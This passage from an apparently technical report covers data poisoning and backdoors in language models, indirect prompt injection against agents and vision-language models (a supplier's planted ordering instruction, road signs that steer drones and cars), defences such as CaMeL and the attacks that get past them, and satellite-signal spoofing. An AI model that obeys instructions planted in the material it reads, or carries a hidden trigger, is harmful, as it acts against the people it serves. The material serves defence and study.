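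The builder of a malicious model can also poison as much of the training data as they like, whereas someone who plants web pages has to stay inconspicuous. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested defences against the second kind of attacker, with 5% or less of the data poisoned. Defences that work at that level may fail on a downloaded model whose builder poisoned more.

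An acceptance test on ordinary inputs is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned models never issued the malicious command on a set of ordinary tasks, and issued it in at most 0.06% of samples on the test tasks with the trigger removed. A digital signature can show who published a model and that nobody has changed it since, but a model with a valid signature can still contain a backdoor.

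### The Pravda network

The best-known claim that someone deliberately poisoned chatbots concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. The group's researchers call this "LLM grooming" and make their case in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

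In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real response in 18.22%, according to infoDOCKET (2025).

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute that this shows manipulation. They entered 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute those references to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search turns up mostly propaganda.

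The two percentages aren't directly comparable. NewsGuard chose stories it knew the network had spread, which makes repetition more likely, and the teams used different questions and chatbots. Both samples are also small and date from 2025.

More importantly, neither percentage shows that the articles changed a model through training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and one that cites a Pravda page may have found it that way. A better test would compare models trained on data from before and after the network's expansion, with web search turned off. The evidence supports the claim that some chatbots have repeated the network's stories, but it is weak on whether training was the cause.

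The 250-document study doesn't settle the matter either, because its trigger almost never appears in clean text, whereas a false story about Ukraine competes with many accurate reports. Graf and colleagues' experiment on company preferences is a closer comparison, and most of the bias in its larger models disappeared after fine-tuning. Stories that reliable outlets have ignored would face less competition, and the data-void explanation and the grooming theory overlap on this point.

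### Voting among separately trained models

Most defences against poisoning rely on spotting bad data or odd behaviour, and an attacker can try to avoid both. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a defence with a mathematical guarantee that holds even if nobody spots the poison. It works in three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training sample to one of k groups, using only the content of that sample.
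2. Engineers train a separate model on each group.
3. All k models classify each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing one sample changes one group, so it can change at most one model and one vote. Suppose 50 models classify a picture from the drone, and 38 vote "van" while 12 vote "empty road". Each vote that an attacker flips from "van" to "empty road" reduces the lead of 26 by two.

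| Votes flipped | Van | Empty road | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 12 | Van |
| 12 | 26 | 24 | Van |
| 13 | 25 | 25 | Depends on the rule for ties |
| 14 | 24 | 26 | Empty road |

Adding or removing up to 13 samples cannot change the result if ties go to "van", because (38 − 12)/2 = 13. The limit is 12 if ties go to "empty road". Altering a sample counts as removing one and adding another, which can affect two groups, so the guarantee covers up to six altered samples under either rule.

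The calculation assumes the worst case, in which one bad sample is enough to corrupt a model and the attacker places each one in a different group. Several bad samples in the same group still control only one vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. The guarantee is only that the poison won't change the answer, so if the clean models would have got the picture wrong, the vote will be wrong too.

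The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from a fraction of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for German traffic signs and for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images of animals and vehicles. The last column gives the number of changes to the training data after which at least half of the test images would provably still be classified correctly.

| Task and type of attack | Models | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
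|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, samples added or removed | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, samples added or removed | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Traffic signs, samples added or removed | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs, samples added or removed | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| Traffic signs, labels changed | 50 | 97.09% | 25 |
| Traffic signs, labels changed | 400 | 95.80% | 176 |

More models can make the guarantee stronger in principle, but past some point they become so inaccurate that their votes are spread across different answers. The results are much better when the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn general features from all the images while using only its own group's labels. This version suits a company that trusts its own footage but not its hired labellers.

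Training takes less time than the number of models suggests, because each one is trained on little data. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 1.5 minutes each on one graphics processor, or 75 minutes in total, and engineers can train them in parallel. Using them takes more computation than using a single model, because all 50 must process every image. This could rule the method out for a battery-powered drone that has to classify many frames a second.

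The guarantee is also small compared with the attacks. It covers nine images, while $60 could have bought 41,000 in LAION-400M. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 500 models that all agreed, each trained on 0.2% of the text. This is hardly practical for a large language model, whose free-form answers are also harder to put to a vote.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the method's guarantees somewhat by using each sample to train several models in a planned way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both the original method and this newer version are within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Large gains would then have to come mainly from models that learn more from less data.

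Engineers can get such models by fine-tuning a copy of a downloaded model on each group, but this can undermine the defence. The guarantee covers only changes to the samples that the engineers divided into groups. If all 50 models start from the same download and it contains a backdoor, the trigger could flip all 50 votes.

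## Text and images that a model takes as instructions

Models sometimes follow instructions contained in the data they process, such as a sentence in an email. An attacker can exploit this without corrupting the training data or the model itself, as planting a backdoor would require.

The weakness comes from how a language model receives its input. Suppose the delivery drone's parts office runs an agent that summarizes suppliers' messages and can also place orders. When an employee asks for a summary, the agent's software joins the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and the messages into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what should come next. Markers show where the request ends and the messages begin, but the markers are tokens too. Training teaches the model to give some parts of the sequence more authority than others, but this learned tendency can fail.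 An ordinary ordering program would store the messages as data and never run them.

Now one supplier, Birch, adds a request to its price list for any AI program reading it to order 500 batteries. A clerk would find this odd and ignore it, but the agent might place the order, because it has a tool for ordering and has just read a request to use it.

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a language model reads while doing a task for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described the attack and demonstrated it on working products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. A more recent case involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that looks up documents to guide its answers. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) report that a vulnerability involving those documents could have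 let an attacker extract data.

Every message, web page or document that such an agent reads is therefore an entry point for an attacker. The possible damage depends on the agent's tools. If the parts agent could only write summaries, Birch could mislead the employee but couldn't spend the company's money. Smith and Ingram point out that an attacker can also run database queries or code through an agent connected to a database or a command line.

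### Signs that steer cars and drones

Some models accept images as well as text. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe the output y of such a vision-language model as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p)),

where I is an image and p is the written prompt. The functions f_v and f_t convert the image and the prompt into the same internal form, and the language model f_l works on both together. Words on a sign in the image can therefore affect the answer much as words in the prompt do.

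Researchers from the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University tested this on three tasks. In the first, a drone has to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded one. The second uses DriveLM, a driving agent that answers questions about six camera images and then picks an action, such as braking. The attacker tries to make it pick a dangerous action, such as driving on while pedestrians cross. The third uses CloudTrack, a program that lets a drone follow an object described in words. The drone has to find a police car, and the attacker labels a civilian car as one.

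Each task ran with two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B, which anyone can download. The attacker couldn't see inside the models but knew the prompt and could send test images. A separate language model generated short phrases, and an optimizer searched for the phrase and colours that worked best across several images.

The table shows how often the models gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows give results for images that were not used to design the signs.

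| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, simulated images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car, simulated images | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving, recorded street images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot car, printed sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot car, printed sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

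The results are clear for GPT-4o but weaker for InternVL, which often gave the wrong answer even with no sign present. In the driving test, the sign raised InternVL's rate of wrong answers by 18 percentage points, but the reported spread on each rate is about 15 points.

In the robot car tests, a second vehicle stood directly ahead, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers took photographs with the robot's camera in different lighting and positions. In one example, GPT-4o detected the vehicle and generated a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but it still generated a command to proceed, with the sign as the stated reason. A better object detector would not have prevented this error, because the model had already detected the obstacle.

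The team also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the drone flew to the roof it chose. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof, but it went to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign.

The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, the full method succeeded on 72.8% of the images used to design the sign. Well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded on 25.5%, and poorly chosen words in optimized colours on 6.3%. The attack therefore depends largely on the model interpreting the sign's words, unlike attacks that use patterns to fool image classifiers. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so bystanders may not understand the instructions on a sign meant for a car.

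UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) calls the study by Burbano and colleagues the first academic exploration of such attacks on AI that controls machines. Other researchers had already used text in a scene to mislead vision-language models, and Burbano and colleagues compare their method with one of these attacks, SceneTAP. Their introduction gives a success rate of up to 95.5% for the police car task, but the highest figure in their results tables is 92.5%.

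The study used only a little over one hundred images, and newer models have since replaced the two it tested. Neither model was trained specifically for driving or flying. The tests also counted the model's answer as the vehicle's decision, but a real car might have a separate emergency brake. The results are good evidence of a weakness in vehicles that leave such choices to a general-purpose model, but they don't show how many vehicles on the road have it.

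Designers cannot protect a car by making its model ignore written text, because the car has to obey stop signs and construction workers who hold up boards. Checking who wrote an instruction could work for a smart speaker that serves one household, but Burbano and colleagues argue that it fails on a public street, where strangers sometimes have good reason to direct traffic. They conclude that the vehicle must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the situation. Defence is easier for the parts office, because no supplier has authority to tell its agent what to buy.

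### Keeping the planner away from the messages

A developer can train a model to ignore instructions in outside text, or can filter or mark the text before the model reads it. Attackers who know how a defence works have usually bypassed it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites tests in which such attackers bypassed twelve recent defences.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) assumes that outside text may fool the model. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper considers it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so its designs restrict what an agent can do.

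CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a detailed design of this kind. It builds on a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two language models. The first, a planner, receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but none of the outside material, and writes a short program for the task. The second reads the outside material and has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each action against the company's policy before taking it.

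Suppose the employee asks the parts agent to summarize today's messages and to order 20 propellers from a supplier called Alder if Alder's price is below $40. The planner might write this program:

| Step | What carries it out | What the interpreter records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch today's messages | Mail tool | The text comes from suppliers |
| 2. Summarize the messages | Reading model | The summary depends on every supplier's message |
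| 3. Find the price in Alder's message | Reading model | The price depends on Alder's message |
| 4. If the price is below $40, order 20 propellers from Alder | Ordering tool, after a policy check | The item, quantity and supplier come from the employee |
| 5. Show the summary | Display | The summary depends on every supplier's message |

Birch's request for 500 batteries can no longer lead to an order. The planner finished the program before the agent opened any messages, and no step in the program buys batteries. The reading model may still treat the request as an instruction, but it has no tool for placing orders, so at worst Birch can corrupt the summary.

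*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term control-flow integrity to mean that the user's request and other trusted information determine every possible sequence of actions. Outside data can affect which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a new one.

The policy check matters when a value from a message becomes part of an action. If the employee had asked to order however many propellers Alder recommends, the plan would contain an order whose size Alder chooses. The interpreter would have a record that the number came from Alder's message, so a policy could block the order or require the employee to confirm it. The company has to write these policies, and Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn that a firm with hundreds of tools could end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules.

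### Test results and costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a simulated office with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals for an attacker, such as making the agent send money. Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's original completion rate on this benchmark at 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a test of CaMeL's published code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded. But without an attack, the agent using CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

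Developers of a rival system have little incentive to make CaMeL perform well, and they had to adapt its code to their test. The choice of language model could also explain much of the gap between 67% and 30%. The gap may also arise because CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle each tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of the format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results.

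The researchers compared agents with and without CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent passes work to several specialists. The table shows the share of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model. The last column shows results for multi-CaMeL, an extension that also controls what the agents pass to one another.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
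| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this test cannot show how much CaMeL adds for the strongest models. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because the benchmark may lack stronger attacks. In large-scale tests, adaptive attacks have had some success against every leading model tested.

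On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Better models seem to write better plans, so these losses may continue to shrink.

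CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median AgentDojo task, using GPT-4o. The second model also adds delay. Tallam and Miller assume that each request to a model takes one to two seconds, so reading ten emails one after another would take 10 to 20 seconds. That would hardly matter for a daily summary of supplier messages but could annoy a customer waiting for a reply.

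### Agents that pass on or save what they read

All the attacks that got past CaMeL in the multi-agent test exploited the same gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate it with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asks the coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants over a chat service. One agent fetches the applicants' records from a database where the attacker has hidden an instruction, and the coordinating agent has the records summarized. Both agents follow their original plans.

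The coordinating agent then puts the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent's planner treats the whole request, including the attacker's instruction, as coming from a trusted user. It writes a plan to send the colleague the summary and email the applicants' data to an outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because one agent trusts text that an earlier agent treated as untrusted.

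The parts office would have the same problem if it split its agent into one that reads messages and one that places orders. The reading agent might pass Birch's message to the ordering agent, whose planner would treat the request for 500 batteries as part of its task.

Multi-CaMeL splits each request that one agent sends to another into an instruction and a set of values. The receiving planner sees the instruction but not the contents of the values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the record of each value's origin when the value moves to another agent. This removed the remaining successful attacks in the test. However, the first agent can no longer base the wording of an instruction on what it has just read, which may account for some of the extra lost work.

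A similar gap can open when an agent saves material between requests. The parts agent might store Birch's message in its notes on Monday and read it while planning an order on Tuesday. *SPA* (2026) proposes keeping the labels on saved material and hiding its contents from the planner in later requests too. It also introduces a version of AgentDojo with several requests in a row, so researchers can measure delayed attacks.

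### False content inside a valid plan

CaMeL does not check whether a message is true. If Alder falsely gives its price as $36 and plans to charge $45, the program will order 20 propellers, even though the employee wanted them only at the lower price. Every step will have followed the plan. A false forecast that sends a drone into a gale exploits the same weakness.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* separates this kind of deception from prompt injection by comparing an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. If Alder gives a false price, the reference agent places the order too, so this isn't a prompt injection. If Alder's message gives $45 but contains an instruction to report $36, the reference agent reports $45 and buys nothing, so an agent that obeys the instruction behaves differently. An agent could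 pass this test and still lose money to a supplier that lies about its prices.

The second case can happen even under CaMeL, because the reading model may follow the instruction and return the wrong price. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls such attacks branch steering. The attacker cannot add a step to the plan but can influence which branch the program follows. A policy could require the employee's approval whenever a supplier's figure determines whether an order goes ahead, but the agent would then save less work.

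Branch steering is a bigger problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because their planner has to prepare for many possible screens without seeing any of them. Foerster and colleagues found that plans for these tasks contained an average of 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. They tested their design on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection. The protected agent completed 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. To benefit from the extra attempts, someone would have to be able to pick out the successful one. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one.

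Many of these plans include a step to close any cookie notice on a web page, and the team attacked that step next. They put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. Checking the page's underlying code caught some versions of the attack but missed others. A second model had trouble detecting fake notices without raising false alarms on harmless pages. Policies for such agents are also difficult to write, because a click at a given point on the screen could close a window or delete a file.

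CaMeL has other gaps. Tallam and Miller note that it trusts the user's request, even though an attacker might have persuaded the user to paste it in. It also doesn't check the text it shows to people, so the summary could repeat an instruction that an employee then follows. Information can also leak indirectly. If a program contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

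The road-sign experiments show why a fixed plan would help less in a vehicle. The signs made the models choose the wrong roof, driving action or car, all of which were options the system already offered. A design like CaMeL could stop a sign from adding a new action, such as switching off the drone's motors in flight, but it would not stop a sign from changing which of two roofs the drone chooses, because the drone has to choose based on what its camera shows.

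## Verifying the origin and integrity of data

CaMeL can record that a price came from Alder's message, but it can't verify that Alder sent the message or that nobody changed it on the way. The recipient can check both if the sender attaches a cryptographic proof to the data.

### Hashes, codes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short value that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. If the drone's engineers know the correct hash of a map, they can download the map from anywhere and check that its hash matches. This check does not protect them if an attacker can replace both the map and the published hash, because the attacker can calculate the correct hash for the replacement map.

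A message authentication code (MAC) is a short code calculated from the message and a secret key. The sender and receiver both hold the key, so the receiver can recalculate the code and compare it with the one received. For a digital signature, the sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used for signing. The receiver still has to know whose public key it is, usually from a certificate signed by an organization the receiver already trusts.

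| Method | Who can create it | Who can check it | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Anyone | Anyone | The file is identical to the one that produced the published hash |
| MAC | Anyone with the secret key | Anyone with the secret key | Someone with the key produced this exact message |
| Signature | The holder of the private key | Anyone | The holder of the private key signed this exact message |

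A match doesn't show that a message is recent. An attacker can save a genuine order for 20 propellers and send it again next week, and it will pass unless it contains a date or serial number that the receiver checks.

### How Galileo authenticates its messages

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, broadcasts to billions of users. If every receiver held the same secret key, an attacker could extract it from one receiver and forge messages for all the others. Digital signatures avoid this problem, but a common type takes up 512 bits, and Galileo's authentication service has only 600 bits per satellite every 30 seconds.

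Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) uses message authentication codes (MACs) and publishes each key after receivers have the code. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence, which takes three 30-second blocks.

| Block | What the satellite sends | What the receiver does |
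|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data on the satellite's orbit and clock | Stores the data |
| 2 | A tag, which is a shortened MAC of that data | Stores the tag |
| 3 | The key that produced the tag | Checks the key, recalculates the tag and compares |

To forge the orbit data, an attacker would need the key while it was still secret. Guessing the tag would almost certainly fail, because receivers have to check at least 40 bits, and a random guess has about a one in 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) chance of being correct.

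The receiver also has to know that the key came from Galileo. The operator creates the keys in advance as a chain, starting with a random key K_N and calculating each of the others from the one before it:

K_i = Hash(K_{i+1}).

The last key calculated is the root, K₀. The satellites then disclose the keys in reverse order, starting with K₁. A receiver that gets K₃ can hash it three times and check that the result is K₀. An attacker who has K₃ can't work out K₄, because nobody can feasibly run a hash backwards. A receiver that misses a few keys can still check the next one by hashing it a few more times.

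Galileo signs the root, so one signature covers the whole chain. The receiver checks the signature with Galileo's public key, which it can get from the satellites or from the European GNSS Service Centre's website. Only some satellites send tags at any given time, but their tags can also cover data from the others.

The design works only if the receiver's clock is roughly right. Once a key is public, anyone can use it to make a valid tag for false data. The receiver therefore compares the time in the signal with its own clock and rejects the signal if they differ by more than a limit, typically 30 seconds. For receivers with poorer clocks, Galileo also sends tags whose keys it releases five minutes later. Inside GNSS's *Galileo Authentication and High Accuracy* describes this need for an outside time source as the method's drawback compared with ordinary signatures.

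### Service status and performance

OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025, and Wang and colleagues call it the only operational service of its kind. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), every truck and bus newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have an OSNMA-equipped tachograph, which records driving times. Romania requires Galileo-authenticated positioning in new patrol vessels, and the company Qualinx has built OSNMA into a chip for small devices such as asset trackers. These rules and product announcements show growing adoption, but not how many receivers in use check the tags.

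The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) sets minimum targets for the service.

| What Galileo must send | Within | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tags for at least four satellites in view | 30 seconds | 95% |
| Tags for all satellites in view | 10 minutes | 80% |
| Tags with the longer key delay for at least four satellites | 4 minutes | 95% |
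| Tags for the data that converts Galileo time to other time systems | 1 minute | 97% |

Galileo met all four targets throughout the first quarter of 2026, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Performance Reports for Q1 2026 are now available!* (2026), though its summary doesn't give the measured percentages for OSNMA. The targets also leave a fair amount of room, since a 5% shortfall would average 72 minutes a day. The figures cover only what the satellites send, excluding interference and receiver faults, so they can't be used to judge how well a drone would receive the tags near a jammer.

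Authentication also delays the first position. A receiver that already has the public key and a verified root needs up to 130 seconds in 95% of cases. Without a verified key from the chain it needs up to 300 seconds, and without the public key up to six hours, because the satellites broadcast that key only every six hours. At top speed, the MK30 would travel 2.6 miles in 130 seconds, more than a third of the way to its farthest customer. The operator can avoid most of this delay by downloading the public key in advance and leaving the receiver on before take-off. *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* (Galan, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues, 2024) also proposes ways to shorten the wait, such as salvaging parts of incomplete messages and combining data from several satellites.

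The European Union restricts OSNMA to uses that don't affect human safety, unless certified or otherwise approved systems supplement it. A drone flying over people would presumably need such a system. The EU doesn't plan to certify receivers, so the drone's maker would have to test for itself whether the receiver does the checks properly.

### Genuine signals that give a false position

OSNMA authenticates the data in a satellite's signal but not the signal's arrival time, and a receiver needs both to calculate its position. An attacker can leave the data untouched and change only the timing.

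A simple version of this attack is meaconing, in which, as ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* explains, someone captures real satellite signals and rebroadcasts them. The reason it works is visible in the equation a receiver solves for each satellite j:

ρ_j = |x_r − x_j| + c × b.

Here ρ_j is the measured distance, x_r and x_j are the positions of the receiver and the satellite, c is the speed of light, and b is the error in the receiver's clock. The receiver has to solve for b because its clock is far less accurate than a satellite's. If an attacker records all the signals at one place and rebroadcasts them d seconds later, every measured distance grows by c × d. The receiver accounts for the increase by adding d to its estimate of b, and calculates the position of the attacker's antenna instead of its own.

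Delaying each satellite's signal by a different amount changes the position a receiver calculates. In *Cryptography Is Not Enough*, Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022) used such delays to shift the calculated position by almost 4,000 kilometres without changing the messages. Their equipment relayed each piece of the signal in less than 24 milliseconds, so a time check that tolerates 30 seconds would not detect the delay.

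The receivers in that test did not check OSNMA, which commercial receivers couldn't yet do. The researchers also assumed that the receiver had no other defences and that the attacker could overpower the real signals. Even so, authenticating the message can't prevent meaconing, because, as *Cryptographic Authentication of Navigation Protocols* explains, the attacker doesn't need to predict what the message will contain.

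Wang and colleagues tested OSNMA-checking receivers by attacking their clocks. OSNMA's time check only establishes that the receiver's clock agrees with the signal, so it passes if both are wrong by the same amount. Some receivers get their time from a network service that doesn't authenticate its answers. An attacker who sets such a receiver's clock back can replay an old recording, or use keys that have since become public to create valid tags for false data. Two commercial and two software-based receivers accepted the false signals as authentic.

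This attack requires access to the receiver's time source as well as a nearby transmitter, so an operator can defend against it by protecting the clock. An inexpensive crystal clock might drift by 20 parts per million, at which rate it would take about 17 days to drift by 30 seconds. A drone that visits its depot daily could set its clock there over an authenticated connection and ignore network time in flight. Meaconing would still work, because it doesn't require a wrong clock.

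Galileo's Signal Authentication Service is designed to counter false timing. Galileo encrypts one of its ranging signals so that outsiders can't generate it. As the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2026) explains, a server publishes pieces of the signal's code that receivers can unlock only with OSNMA keys released later. A receiver can record the signal, wait for the key, and then check whether the recording contains the right code and when that code arrived.

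Five Galileo satellites transmitted an encrypted signal for two hours on 16 September 2026, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions from it, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*. Validation will follow in 2027, before the service becomes operational.

The new service should make it much harder to delay each satellite's signal separately, because an attacker can't easily pick out one signal without knowing its code. Rebroadcasting all the signals together needs no code, so it may still work against a receiver without an accurate clock of its own. The receiver also can't check a signal until the key arrives. If that took 30 seconds, a drone at top speed would fly almost a kilometre before it detected the problem.

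### Training files, models and logs

Stored data is easier to authenticate than a satellite signal because a signature of a few hundred bits adds little to the size of an image or a model. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

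For datasets that consist of web addresses, the agencies want maintainers to publish a hash of every file and users to discard any file that doesn't match its hash. This would stop someone who buys an expired domain from swapping the images. Maintainers should also download the files again from time to time and investigate any that have changed.

The agencies recommend that organizations sign original datasets, and that anyone who later changes the data sign the new version. They prefer signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. They also want a signed log to which people can add entries but whose old entries nobody can alter unnoticed. For the drone's van detector, the log might look like this:

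| Entry | Step | Who signs | Hashes in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Download street images | Data engineer | Every image |
| 2 | Add recordings from the fleet | Collection server | Every recording |
| 3 | Crop and resize | Data engineer | Every file before and after |
| 4 | Add labels | Labelling contractor | The files and their labels |
| 5 | Train the model | Training server | The data and the finished model |

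Each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry. If someone alters entry 2, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 3. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, but would also need the signers' private keys to replace the signatures. A copy of the latest hash on a separate system would reveal the change even if the intruder had those keys.

The agencies say engineers should check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop and audit the data if the check fails. When the run ends, the engineers can sign a hash of the model, and each drone can be set to load only a file that matches the hash. This protects the model from changes between the training server and the drone. A backdoor that entered at step 4 would still be in the signed model, but the log would help the engineers identify the labels the contractor supplied and retrain without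 them.

For models from other developers, the agencies suggest requiring a formal certification that the training data contained no known compromised data. The word "known" makes the certification weak, because a developer who never checked the data could honestly sign it. The agencies also say developers should ideally provide evidence that their filtering works, which would be more useful.

Data collected from the web is the hardest to verify, because no trusted original exists from which to calculate a hash. The agencies suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. They advise organizations that can't check such data properly to avoid it until better ways to establish trust exist. The company could follow this advice for its van detector by using its own footage, but a developer of large language models would have to give up most of its training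 text.

It is hard to tell how many organizations follow the guidance. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages federal agencies, defence companies and infrastructure operators to review it. The clearest evidence that developers use such checks still comes from the image datasets whose maintainers added hashes after the study by Carlini and colleagues, before the guidance existed.

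### Signed photographs

C2PA is a technical standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, for recording the history of photographs and other media. A camera that supports it can attach a signed record that contains the device, the time, perhaps the place, and a hash of the image. An editing program can add a second signed record that lists the changes and refers to the first. The public name for these records is Content Credentials.

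Suppose a navy receives a photograph of a frigate near its coast. A valid record could show that a certain model of camera took the picture on Tuesday and that someone later cropped it. If anyone had pasted in the frigate without signing a new record, the hash would not match. But if the photographer had pointed the camera at a picture of a frigate on a good screen, everything would match. The location could also be false if the camera got it from a spoofed satellite receiver.

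The NSA and its partners recommend Content Credentials for tracing media, but quote a warning that the metadata alone doesn't show whether the content is "true". The metadata gives analysts context, such as the date, to compare with other evidence.

### False data with a valid signature

The main objection to authentication is that a signature shows who sent the data and that nobody has changed it, but not that the data is true. How much this matters depends on the attack, as the table shows for cases from earlier in the report.

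| Case | Would authentication stop it? |
|---|---|
| Someone invents tracks for warships | Yes, if the real ships sign their reports and tracking sites check |
| A sanctioned tanker broadcasts a false position | No, because the tanker would sign the false report itself |
| A ship's receiver accepts a spoofed satellite signal | Partly, if the receiver checks OSNMA |
| Someone buys an expired domain and swaps the images | Yes, with hashes from the time of listing |
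| A labelling contractor adds a backdoor | No, but a log can help trace it |
| One person runs 1,000 simulated cars on a traffic map | Only if the service limits how many keys one person can get |
| A printed sign misleads a drone's camera | No, because the camera records a real sign |

Authentication works well against outsiders who impersonate a sender or alter data in transit or storage, but it does little against a dishonest or deceived sender, or against someone who changes the scene in front of a sensor. An honest sender can also sign something harmful. The software update behind the Pendleton crashes would presumably have passed a signature check, because it came from the company itself.

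Authentication is useful even though authenticated data can be inaccurate. Anyone who can reach an unsigned weather feed can send false data to a drone that relies on it. If the feed is signed, an attacker has to deceive or corrupt the supplier, or steal its key, and the signed records show whose data was false.
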